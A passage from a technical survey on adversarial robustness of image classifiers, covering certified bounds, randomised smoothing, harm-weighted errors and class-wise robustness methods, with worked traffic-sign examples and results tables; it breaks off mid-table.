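where |W| stands for the weights without their minus signs. A ReLU then acts on the two ends of the range.

In the two-neuron network, the first neuron has centre 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 and radius 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3, so its range is 0.7 to 1.3. The second has centre 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1 and the same radius, so its range is −0.2 to 0.4 before the ReLU and 0 to 0.4 after it. The score for "stop" is therefore at least 0.7 and the score for "speed limit" at most 0.8. IBP's bounds allow both extremes at once, which would put "stop" behind by 0.1, so IBP cannot certify the picture.

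No single picture produces both extremes, because the lowest score for "stop" requires the first pixel to be 0.45 and the highest score for "speed limit" requires it to be 0.75. In the true worst case, which the linear program found, "stop" still leads by 0.2. The loss there is 0.60, while IBP's bound is 0.74. With a smaller budget of 0.1, IBP's lower bound for "stop" is 0.8 and its upper bound for "speed limit" is 0.6, so it certifies the picture.

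IBP worked better for training, although its bounds are looser. Computing them takes about as long as two forward passes, so Gowal and colleagues could train larger networks and tune them more carefully. They also started with a budget of zero and raised it gradually, which kept training stable. The weights adapted until the bounds became tight for the network being trained. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy rose from 21.78% for the best earlier method to 32.04%. De Palma attributes the advantage of loose bounds to a smoother loss, which is easier to minimise.

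Networks trained only on IBP's bounds are poor at ordinary classification. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, list one with a clean accuracy of 48.51% on CIFAR-10. Newer methods therefore mix the two kinds of training, with a loss such as

(1 − α) × (loss under attack) + α × (loss from IBP).

When Melis and colleagues tested values of α between 0.0005 and 0.05, lowering α improved clean accuracy, but below a certain point certified accuracy collapsed. The mixed loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a separate program has to verify the finished network. This verifier splits undecided neurons into their positive and negative cases and bounds each one until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

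### Randomised smoothing

Convex relaxation and IBP have to track the changes an attacker could make through every layer, which is difficult in large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid this by using only the labels the network outputs. They make many copies of a picture, add different random noise to each, have the network label them all and return the most common label. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the network alone.

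The noise shifts every pixel value by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change with an L2 size below R can alter the smoothed classifier's label, where

R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_top) − Φ⁻¹(p_runner-up)].

Here p_top is the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_runner-up is the probability that it gives the second most common. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, and probabilities below one half give negative values.

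Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that, for noisy copies of a yield sign, the network answers "yield" with probability 0.70, "stop" with 0.25 and "speed limit" with 0.05. Φ⁻¹(0.70) is about 0.524 and Φ⁻¹(0.25) is about −0.674, so

R = 0.25 × (0.524 + 0.674) ≈ 0.30.

If the attacker moves the picture by a distance d, all its noisy copies move with it. When d is small compared with σ, the new cloud of noisy copies largely overlaps the old one, so the votes cannot change much. In the worst case, the probability of "yield" falls to Φ(0.524 − d/σ) while that of "stop" rises to Φ(−0.674 + d/σ). At d = 0.30, both are about 0.47 and the vote is tied. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone.

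The method works for a network of any design if it classifies noisy pictures well. Cohen and colleagues trained their network on noisy pictures. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* instead follows later work in which an image generator removes the noise before a large ready-made classifier labels the picture.

No one can compute the exact probabilities for a deep network, so the procedure estimates them by sampling (the Monte Carlo method). Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of each picture to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to find a value that p_top almost certainly exceeds. They limit the chance of a false certificate to 0.1% per picture.

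### Every wrong label counts

A standard certificate rules out a change to any other label. Convex relaxation requires the true class to score higher than each other class, and IBP compares the lowest score of the true class with the highest score of every other class. In randomised smoothing, the radius depends on the runner-up because it is the label that could replace the top one under the smallest perturbation.

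This happens even when confusing the true class with the runner-up is harmless. For the yield sign, the runner-up is "stop", and that error has a harm of 1 in the cost matrix given earlier, against 6 for "speed limit". If the two wrong labels swapped probabilities, "speed limit" would be the runner-up, but the certified radius would still be 0.30. In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard radius is valid but conservative when only some errors are harmful, and they develop certificates that cover only those errors.

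In practice, smoothing usually ignores even which label is the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues estimate only p_top and treat all other labels as one class with probability 1 − p_top. The formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_top), and the radius for the yield sign shrinks from 0.30 to 0.26, before any allowance for sampling error. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still describes this as the standard simplification.

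Merging all the wrong labels into one matters more when there are many of them. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the merged version certifies nothing when p_top is one half or less. The runner-up formula still gives a radius of about 0.35 when σ = 0.5, the top label has probability 0.45 and nine others share the rest equally. In an experiment in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), bounding the runner-up's probability separately raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61.

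A certificate also doesn't show that the label is right. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that if a network is confidently wrong about a picture, the certificate only guarantees the same wrong label for nearby pictures. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because it counts a picture only if its label is both certified and correct.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

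Melis and colleagues combine IBP with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate the outputs of an adversarially trained teacher. They report the highest certified accuracies so far for ReLU networks on the benchmarks they tested. SortNet, an earlier design without ReLU neurons, still does better at the larger CIFAR-10 budget.

SortNet is a Lipschitz network, which means that its design limits how quickly its scores can change as the input changes. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, moving the picture by d moves the vector of scores by at most d. For L2 changes, the top label's lead over the runner-up, divided by √2, is then a certified radius, and computing it takes one forward pass. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports results for another Lipschitz network, BRONet-L.

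| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | IBP with distillation | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 2/255 | IBP with distillation | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | IBP with distillation | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet, L∞ 1/255 | IBP with distillation | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |
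| CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | BRONet-L | 81.6% | – | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 108/255 | BRONet-L | 81.6% | – | 42.5% |

TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and 200 classes.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy in the table is 40.39%, while the network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained reaches 73.71% under attack. That network is much larger and was trained on hundreds of millions of generated images, which may explain most of the difference. Melis and colleagues used the same seven-layer design for their teacher and student. Under AutoAttack, the teacher reaches only 41.99% and the student 36.69%, and the verifier certifies all but 0.85 points of the student's accuracy. Making the network provable therefore lowered accuracy under attack by about five points and clean accuracy by almost 20, from 73.55% to 53.69%.

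The teacher's own certified accuracy is listed as approximately zero, based on a small test in which the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. The teacher resists AutoAttack on about two-fifths of the test pictures, so many of its answers may be safe even though no one can prove it.

It is unclear whether certified training would gain as much from scale as adversarial training has. Melis and colleagues used small networks, but Lipschitz networks have recently grown much larger. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained some with one to two billion weights. At an L2 budget of 1, they report gains of up to 8% in certified accuracy on ImageNet over earlier Lipschitz networks, and they found that accuracy was still improving as the networks grew.

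### Small budgets, computation and confidence

Certified accuracy falls quickly as the budget grows. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. A full-size ImageNet picture has about 150,000 colour values, so an attacker who spreads a change of 0.5 evenly can move each value by only a third of one level out of 255. The usual L∞ budget for attacks on ImageNet allows a change of four levels in every value. More noise permits larger radii but hides more of the picture, and clean accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

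A certificate also covers only the distance measure used in its proof. BRONet-L is certified against L2 changes, and its accuracy fell to 21.0% when researchers attacked it with L∞ changes of up to 8/255. In a CIFAR-10-sized image, an L∞ change of 8/255 can have an L2 size of 1.74, about four times the largest L2 budget in the table.

Smoothing moves much of the computation from training to use. Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, or over 1,500 hours for the 50,000 pictures in the standard validation set. Labelling a picture with 100 noisy copies took only 0.15 seconds, but so few copies cannot support a large certified radius. Lipschitz networks avoid this extra computation, and their certificates are also deterministic, meaning they do not depend on random samples.

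The 0.1% chance of a false certificate applies to each picture, so 10,000 pictures would produce up to ten false certificates on average. Sampling also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5, even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label.

The smoothed classifier abstains when a vote is too close, to keep its own error rate low. An attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot make a wrong label win, but can force the classifier to abstain by bringing the vote close to a tie. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying that the top label keeps a minimum lead over the others, which would prevent forced abstentions but shorten the radius.

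## Where the training objective stops distinguishing between attacks

The objective of adversarial training combines a loss, an attack that raises it, and an average over training pictures. None of these depends on how much harm an error would do.

### The loss and the average

The simplest loss is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. Its average under the strongest possible attack is the robust error, the share of pictures on which an attacker can cause any error. A stop sign adds 1 to the total whether the network classifies it as "yield" or as "speed limit". *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) points out that, in this sense, adversarial training defends against every goal an attacker could have.

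Training cannot use the 0-1 loss directly, because a tiny change to the weights usually changes no answers, so the gradient is zero. It uses cross-entropy, −log p_y, instead. Luo and colleagues observe that this loss depends only on the probability of the true class. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of "stop" to 0.40. The loss is 0.92 whether "yield" has 0.55 and "speed limit" 0.05, or the reverse. But in the cost matrix given earlier, mistaking "stop" for "yield" has a harm of 4, and mistaking it for "speed limit" has a harm of 10.

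TRADES adds a term that compares each class's probability before and after the attack, but it weights each class by its probability on the unaltered picture, which need not be related to harm.

Averaging over pictures causes a different distortion because it weights each class by its frequency. If a training set contains 900 speed limit signs and 100 stop signs, lowering the loss by 0.1 on every speed limit sign improves the average as much as lowering it by 0.9 on every stop sign. Training therefore gives less weight to protecting stop signs, even though errors on them do more harm. A dataset with equal numbers in each class removes this bias, but equal weights do not reflect harm either.

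### Why the training attack favours the easiest wrong class

FGSM and PGD both follow the gradient of the loss. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the scores is p − y, the network's probabilities minus the true label, written as a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. If the network gives a stop sign probabilities of 0.60 for "stop", 0.35 for "yield" and 0.05 for "speed limit", the gradient is

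(0.60, 0.35, 0.05) − (1, 0, 0) = (−0.40, 0.35, 0.05).

The attack lowers the score for "stop" and raises the scores for "yield" and "speed limit", but it pushes seven times as hard towards "yield".

An attacker changes pixels and not scores, so the direction of the attack also depends on how each score responds to each pixel. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the formula for the pixels, which multiplies each score's own gradient by the numbers above. Because −0.40 is −0.35 − 0.05, the terms can be regrouped:

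∇ₓL = 0.35 × ∇ₓ(z_yield − z_stop) + 0.05 × ∇ₓ(z_speed − z_stop).

The first gradient on the right is the direction of a targeted attack towards "yield", and the second is the direction of one towards "speed limit". An untargeted attack therefore combines all the targeted ones, weighted by the probability that the network currently gives each wrong class. In this example, the error with a harm of 10 gets one-seventh the weight of the error with a harm of 4.

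The imbalance tends to grow during the attack. If an attacker could change the scores directly and moved each one by its gradient, the probability of "yield" would rise to 0.52 after one step and 0.75 after two, while "speed limit" would stay near 0.05. After two steps, the push towards "yield" would be 15 times as strong. Attacks therefore tend to drift towards the most likely wrong class, though in a real network "speed limit" could still overtake "yield" if its score were much more sensitive to the pixels.

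As a result, the network trains mostly on stop signs that resemble yield signs to it, and seldom on stop signs that resemble speed limits. Training partly corrects this, because it generates new attacks as the weights change. Once the network resists the change to "yield", attacks shift toward other targets. But this can at best make the targets equally difficult to reach. It does not train the network to resist the more harmful change more strongly.

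### Searching for each wrong class separately

An attack that maximises cross-entropy can also miss errors. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two possible outputs for the same picture. With ten classes, one output might give the true class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The answer is correct, but the loss is 2.21. The other output gives the true class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51, so the answer is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. Maximising cross-entropy selects the first output and so misses the error.

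Their alternative gives the attacker a different objective from the defender:

1. For each wrong class j, search within the budget for the change that maximises the margin z_j − z_y, which is the wrong class's lead over the true class.
2. Compare the results for the K − 1 wrong classes and keep the change with the largest margin.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss on the picture with that change, and adjust the weights to lower it.

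A positive margin means that the network gives a wrong answer. If the search were exact and found no positive margin, no change within the budget could cause an error. Robey and colleagues call this formulation a non-zero-sum game because the attacker maximises a different quantity from the one the defender minimises. In the standard objective, both sides use cross-entropy, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

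Searching separately for each target class works well as a test of robustness. On nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, Robey and colleagues' attack gave robust accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's, using 30 steps per target and no restarts. Croce and Hein had earlier compared targeted and untargeted versions of one of their attacks. The targeted version found more errors on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. One model's robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted version and 35.93% under the targeted version. The targeted version ran nine searches per image and the untargeted version ran five, which may explain part of the difference. On MNIST, the untargeted version usually did better.

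The benefits for training are less clear. Robey and colleagues' ten-step version reached 44.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack they used to compare training methods, against 44.36% for ordinary ten-step PGD training. Their version was more stable as training continued, with accuracy under a 40-step attack falling only from 45.22% to 45.00%, while the PGD network's fell from 45.91% to 39.45%. Clean accuracy was also slightly higher, at 85.37% against 83.71%. But each training picture needs a separate search for every wrong class, which means nine searches for CIFAR-10, 42 for GTSRB and 999 for ImageNet.

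Harm still plays no part in the procedure. Suppose the search for attacks on a stop sign finds a margin of 0.8 for "yield" and 0.3 for "speed limit". Both attacks succeed, but the second step keeps only the one for "yield" because that target is easiest to reach. The search has already found an attack for every wrong class, so the second step could choose by harm instead.

### How much harm a given robust error allows

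None of this would matter if training removed all the errors. For each picture, let h be the highest cost among the errors that an attacker can cause within the budget, or zero if the attacker can cause none. Let c_min and c_max be the lowest and highest costs of any error in the cost matrix. On every picture where some error is possible, h lies between c_min and c_max. Averaging over all the pictures gives

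c_min × robust error ≤ expected harm ≤ c_max × robust error.

The upper limit provides the mathematical case for a uniform defence, because it implies that if the robust error is zero, the expected harm is also zero. If all errors are equally harmful, the two limits are equal and robust accuracy fully determines the expected harm.

When some errors do more harm than others and the network is imperfect, the lower and upper limits on expected harm can be far apart. The best-ranked CIFAR-10 network has a robust error of about 25%. If the harm from an error ranged from 1 to 100, the network's expected harm could be anywhere from 0.25 to 25 per picture. Robust accuracy would have to reach 99% to guarantee, on its own, an expected harm of 1 or less. The robust error measured by an attack may also be lower than the true robust error. Certified accuracy avoids this problem, because expected harm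 is at most c_max, the largest harm from one error, times the share of pictures without a certificate for the correct label. But that share is about 60% for the best certified CIFAR-10 network at the same budget, so the guarantee is weak.

An invented example shows how robust accuracy can favour the more dangerous of two networks. The test set has 100 images of each of three kinds of sign. Classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign counts as 100 units of harm, and every other error counts as 1.

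| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Images an attacker can make it misclassify, per class | 20 | 25 |
| Robust accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Stop signs it classifies as speed limits under attack | 10 | 2 |
| Other errors | 50 | 73 |
| Total harm | 10 × 100 + 50 = 1,050 | 2 × 100 + 73 = 273 |
| Robust cost per image | 3.5 | 0.91 |

A leaderboard would rank A above B, although A's robust cost is almost four times as high. Ten of A's 60 errors account for 95% of its harm. B would be the safer choice even if the harms were less extreme. If c is the harm from classifying a stop sign as a speed limit, A's total harm is 10c + 50 and B's is 2c + 73, so B's is lower whenever c is above about 2.9.

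The example shows that the two rankings can disagree, but not how often they do. Measuring that requires targeted attacks on the pairs of classes that are harmful to confuse. An untargeted attack may turn a stop sign into a yield sign, and the test will record a failure without showing that another change within the allowed size would have turned the same sign into a speed limit sign.

### The errors that remain

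Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* that the errors remaining after adversarial training follow a pattern. Raising robust accuracy may therefore not reduce the harmful ones. They trained four networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, each with a different method, including PGD training, TRADES and MART, and attacked each network with ten-step PGD. For more than 80% of test pictures, the attack either succeeded against all four networks or failed against all four. It succeeded against all four for up to 40% of the pictures. The networks also tended to confuse the same classes, and an attacked picture that fooled one network was very likely to fool the others.

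Switching from one uniform method to another may therefore leave the same dangerous pair exposed. But the networks in this experiment were fairly small. The best-ranked CIFAR-10 network fails on only about 25% of test pictures under a stronger attack, so larger networks and more training data must have removed many of these errors.

Wang and colleagues blame the persistent errors on the training objective, which they argue is too strict in requiring the network to put an attacked picture in the same class as the original. Their method adds a dummy class for each real one, lets the network assign difficult attacked pictures to the dummy, and then converts the dummy label back to the real one. They report better accuracy than the standard methods on both clean and attacked pictures, but their objective still contains no costs.

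### Limited capacity and overlapping classes

Luo and colleagues instead suggest that errors remain because moving a boundary to stop one attack can open the way for another. This could happen because the network's size and design limit its capacity, which is how complicated its boundaries can be. A boundary far enough from both the stop signs and the yield signs may exist, but the network may be unable to represent it. Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, notes that Madry's form of adversarial training already needs high-capacity networks.

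The conflict can also come from the data, and then a larger network would not help. Suppose each picture is a single number, 0.3 for a stop sign and 0.7 for a yield sign. The classifier outputs "stop" for values below some boundary and "yield" for values above it.

- With a budget of 0.15, an attacker can raise the stop sign to at most 0.45 and lower the yield sign to at least 0.55. A boundary at 0.5 protects both.
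- With a budget of 0.25, the stop sign can reach 0.55 and the yield sign can reach 0.45. A boundary at 0.56 protects the stop sign but exposes the yield sign, a boundary at 0.44 does the opposite, and a boundary at 0.5 exposes both.

At the larger budget, boundaries of 0.44 and 0.56 have the same 0-1 loss, since each leaves one sign exposed. Under the cost matrix, 0.56 is better, because classifying a stop sign as "yield" has a harm of 4 and the reverse error has a harm of 1.

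It is unclear how common such conflicts are in practice. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 44% to 75%, which would have been impossible if every protected picture exposed another. But Bartoldson and colleagues found that people could not reliably recognise the original class in about 7% of CIFAR-10 test pictures after an attack, so the classes may overlap for those pictures at the usual budget. The evidence supports a conflict for some pictures, and probably for networks of a fixed size, but not for every pair of attacks.

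### The lowest loss any classifier can reach

Overlap between classes also limits how well any classifier can do, whatever its size. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) shows how to calculate this limit for a given set of images. Earlier work had done so only for the 0-1 loss.

For cross-entropy, the calculation gives each picture a number ψ, the probability that a classifier can guarantee for the true class under attack. If an attacker can turn pictures from several classes into the same picture, their values of ψ cannot add up to more than 1, because the classifier's probabilities for that shared picture add up to 1. The lower bound is the smallest average of −log ψ that these constraints allow.

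In the example with one-number pictures, an attacker with a budget of 0.15 cannot turn both signs into the same picture, so both values of ψ can be 1 and the lower bound on the average loss is zero. With a budget of 0.25, the attacker can turn either sign into a picture with the value 0.5, so the two values of ψ can total at most 1. The best choice is 0.5 for each, and no classifier can have an average loss below 0.69.

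The general theorem covers any loss that is convex in the probabilities, which means that averaging two outputs never gives a higher loss than averaging their losses. Expected harm, the cost of each wrong answer multiplied by its probability, is a weighted sum of the probabilities and so meets this condition. Let q be the probability of "stop" that the classifier gives the shared picture. The three losses then favour different values of q:

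| Loss | Total for the two signs | Best value of q |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1 loss | (1 − q) + q = 1 | Any |
| Cross-entropy | −log q − log(1 − q) | 0.5 |
| Expected harm | 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q | 1 |

The expected harm is 2.5 at q = 0.5 and 1 at q = 1. Some error is unavoidable at this budget, and the choice of loss determines which sign the error affects. Cross-entropy splits the risk evenly between the two signs, even though one error is four times as harmful as the other.

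García Trillos and García Trillos tested their method on 200 MNIST images of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. The lower bound rose with the attacker's budget, because a larger budget lets the attacker make more images coincide. For cross-entropy, their new bound was higher than the one from the 0-1 loss, and so closer to what a classifier could achieve. They did not obtain cross-entropy results for large L∞ budgets, because the optimisation program did not finish within its allotted steps. The experiment was small and did not involve training a neural network, so it does not show how much of a real network's robust error is unavoidable.

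### Are targeted attacks too weak to matter?

Researchers have disagreed about whether targeted attacks are harder to carry out than untargeted ones, which could be a reason to give dangerous errors no special treatment. According to Lindqvist, Carlini and Wagner considered targeted attacks stronger, while Kurakin and colleagues found them much weaker, including those aimed at whichever target was hardest to reach. Lindqvist also found targeted attacks weaker in experiments with randomly chosen targets on small undefended networks.

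In principle, an untargeted attack is no harder than a targeted one, since it succeeds whenever any targeted attack does. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes this point but adds that, in practice, trying each target in turn can work better than a single untargeted search. Many untargeted attacks reduce confidence in the correct answer, while targeted attacks increase confidence in a particular wrong one, and the two searches can end at different inputs. Croce and Hein's comparison supports this. An attack on one fixed target is therefore usually weaker than an untargeted attack, but attacking every target in turn is often stronger.

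Targeted attacks also work less well when the attacker cannot inspect the network. One team in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) found that its targeted attack transferred poorly to other networks. When the team varied the images at random while building the attack, the classifiers typically gave a wrong answer, but not the one the team wanted. In some settings, an attacker is therefore less likely to succeed in making a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and a realistic threat model should allow for that.

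However, average success rates hide large differences between targets. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports success rates for five target classes from CIFAR-100, using attacks on networks without adversarial training. Against a ResNet, a widely used type of network, the attack succeeded in 95.3% of attempts to make the network answer "bicycle" but only 14.6% of attempts to make it answer "road". The average over the five targets was 69%. "Road" was also the hardest target for the other four networks tested. The paper attributes this to networks recognising some classes by features such as colour, which small changes to a picture cannot easily imitate.

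How easy an attack is depends on the true class as well as the target. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) notes that it is easier to make a network mistake one kind of dog for another than perfume for a padlock. A melanoma can look much like a harmless mole, so one of the most dangerous errors in medicine may also be one of the easiest to cause. We therefore can't assume that the errors left by a uniform defence will be mostly harmless.

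An attack with a low success rate can still be important if it causes enough harm. An attack that succeeds 14.6% of the time and causes a harm of 100 has an expected harm of 14.6 per attempt, compared with 0.953 for an attack that succeeds 95.3% of the time and causes a harm of 1.

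## Which classes stay weak, and attempts to even them out

Adversarial training leaves some classes much weaker than others, even when each class has the same number of training examples. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 using ten-step PGD at 8/255. Under a 20-step PGD attack with the same budget, it classified 71.9% of ships correctly but only 21.2% of cats. Several groups have tried to narrow such gaps by changing how much each picture or class counts in training. Their methods treat errors differently according to how hard the picture or class is to classify, not how much harm the error would cause.

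### Robust accuracy class by class

Under AutoAttack, a ResNet-18 trained in this way had an average accuracy of 47.01% across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but only 18.80% on the weakest. On unaltered pictures, the average was 83.81% and the weakest class scored 65.40%. Part of the weakness therefore comes from some classes being harder to classify even without an attack, but AutoAttack widens the gap between the average and the weakest class from 18 to 28 percentage points.

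The classes' accuracies under AutoAttack cluster around 60% and 23%. TRADES raises the clusters to about 64% and 27%, but the gap between them stays the same.

Zhi and colleagues also tabulated how often the network mistook each class for each of the others under 20-step PGD (a confusion matrix). The network confused cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs with one another much more often than it confused other classes. To explain this, they mapped the internal features of an undefended network. Cats lay close to dogs, birds and deer, and far from automobiles and trucks, so an attacker has to move a cat less far to reach "dog" than to reach "truck". Reducing many dimensions to two can distort the longer distances, but the map agrees with the confusion matrix.

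The matrix comes from an untargeted attack and records only one wrong answer per picture, so each count is a lower limit on what a targeted attack could achieve for that pair. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness* includes a map with each pair measured separately, but the map is for a certified MNIST network.

Error rates also vary between classes on ImageNet. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, measured the standard deviation of error rates across its 1,000 classes. For a ResNet-50 on unaltered pictures, adversarial training raised the standard deviation from 15.65 to 17.78 points. The increase was similar with a corrected set of labels, so mistakes in the original labels do not explain it.

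### Giving some pictures more weight

MART, a variant of adversarial training, gives more weight to pictures that are hard for the network even without an attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) bases this weighting on an experiment with a small CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. The network misclassified 13% of its training pictures before any attack. Retraining it without attacking those pictures sharply reduced its robust accuracy. Leaving out the attack on an equal number of correctly classified pictures made little difference.

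They then tried changing the loss on the misclassified pictures. Adding a term for instability, similar to the one in TRADES, improved robustness considerably, and more than adding it to the same number of correctly classified ones. MART builds this into its loss. If x is the unaltered picture and x′ the attacked one, the loss is

−log p_y(x′) − log(1 − max p_j(x′)) + λ × KL(p(x), p(x′)) × (1 − p_y(x)),

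where the maximum is over the wrong classes j and λ sets the strength of the last term. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class. The last is the instability term, multiplied by 0.1 if the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the unaltered picture and by 0.8 if it gives it 0.2.

Unlike cross-entropy alone, the first two terms together depend on how the probability is divided among the wrong classes, but not on which class gets which share. For an attacked stop sign with probabilities of 0.40 for "stop", 0.55 for "yield" and 0.05 for "speed limit", they add up to 1.71. Swapping the probabilities of "yield" and "speed limit" leaves the sum unchanged. The swap generally changes the instability term, but as in TRADES, that term depends on the network's own probabilities for the unaltered picture, not on how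 harmful each mistake would be.

Zeng and colleagues proposed a weighted minimax risk in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?* (2020), arguing that an attacker may concentrate on the most vulnerable pictures. Their objective multiplies each picture's loss under attack by a weight proportional to

exp(−α × m), with m = p_y(x′) − max p_j(x′).

The margin m is the true class's probability minus that of the most likely wrong class, and α controls how strongly the weights differ. The stop sign above has a margin of −0.15. With α = 2, it gets about seven times the weight of a sign that the network classifies correctly under attack, with a probability of 0.90 for the true class and 0.06 for the runner-up.

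Both methods weight pictures by difficulty regardless of class, so a hard picture of a ship gains as much weight as an equally hard picture of a cat. A weak class benefits only indirectly, because it contains more hard pictures. The gains reported in the MART experiments are in average robustness.

### Giving some classes more weight

Other methods weight whole classes. Let R_k be the average loss on attacked pictures of class k. The objective then becomes

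min over θ of w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_K R_K,

with weights that add up to 1. Equal weights give ordinary adversarial training on a balanced dataset.

Fair robust learning (FRL), which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2021, takes a network that has already had adversarial training and fine-tunes it. After each round, it adjusts the weight of class k by

α × (error of class k − average error − τ),

where τ is the gap it tolerates and α sets the speed. With both set to 0.05, the weight of a class with an error of 80% rises by 0.0125 when the average error is 50%. FRL applies this rule separately to errors on unaltered pictures and to answers that change under attack. It can also give a vulnerable class a larger perturbation budget in training, so that the network practises on stronger attacks.

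Class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training (CFA), from Wei and colleagues in 2023, changes the budgets in the opposite direction. It trains class k with a budget of

ε_k = (λ + A_k) × ε,

where A_k is the class's current robust accuracy and λ is a constant. With λ = 0.5, a class at 20% trains with 0.7ε and a class at 70% with 1.2ε. The reasoning is that an attack at the full budget can make a hard picture too difficult to learn from. FRL and CFA thus disagree about whether a weak class needs stronger or weaker attacks in training.

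Worst-class adversarial training (WAT) and class-focused online learning (CFOL), both from 2023, instead minimise the loss of whichever class is doing worst:

min over θ of max over k of R_k.

If training worked on one class at a time, the others would get worse, so WAT updates all the class weights gradually with a rule called Hedge. It multiplies each weight by exp(ηR_k), where R_k is the class's loss and η is a step size, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose three classes have losses of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5 and start with equal weights. With η = 1, the weights become 0.21, 0.28 and 0.51 after one round. If the losses stay the same, they become 0.11, 0.21 and 0.68 after a second round.

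### Training for the worst mix of classes

Zhi and colleagues object that most of these rules are heuristics, and that they adjust the weights and the network in separate steps. Their own method, class optimal distribution adversarial training (CODAT), uses distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares a model for the worst case within a set of possible data distributions. Here each distribution is a mix of classes, with a share p_k for class k. The method considers every mix that is close enough to an even one:

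K × Σ (p_k − 1/K)² ≤ η.

In this formula, η is the limit on how uneven the mix may be. If η is 0, only the even mix qualifies, and for ten classes the limit would have to reach 9 before one class could take all the weight. The worst mix has an exact solution,

p_k = (1/K) × [1 + √(η/V) × (R_k − R̄)],

where R̄ is the mean of the class losses and V is their variance. With this solution in place, the objective simplifies to

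min over θ of R̄ + √(ηV).

CODAT therefore minimises the average loss plus a penalty for unequal losses. The three losses in the previous example have a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.14. With η = 0.3, the setting Zhi and colleagues chose for ResNet-18, the weights are 0.14, 0.28 and 0.58. The weighted loss is 1.20, which equals the mean plus the penalty.

Raising η improves the weakest class at first and then makes it worse, while average robust accuracy falls throughout. Training often fails when η is too large, which Zhi and colleagues attribute to the model becoming too conservative. The formula may contribute, because in the example any η above 0.875 gives the easiest class a negative weight, so training would try to raise its loss. The estimates of each class's loss are also noisy, because they come from a batch of 128 pictures, which has about 13 per class on CIFAR-10 and about one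 on CIFAR-100.

### What the weakest class gains and the average loses

Zhi and colleagues compared most of these methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18, a perturbation limit of 8/255 and the other groups' published code. Balance adversarial training (BAT) is another 2023 method that tries to even out the classes.

| Training method | Average clean accuracy | Average under AutoAttack | Weakest class under AutoAttack |
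|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.81% | 47.01% | 18.80% |
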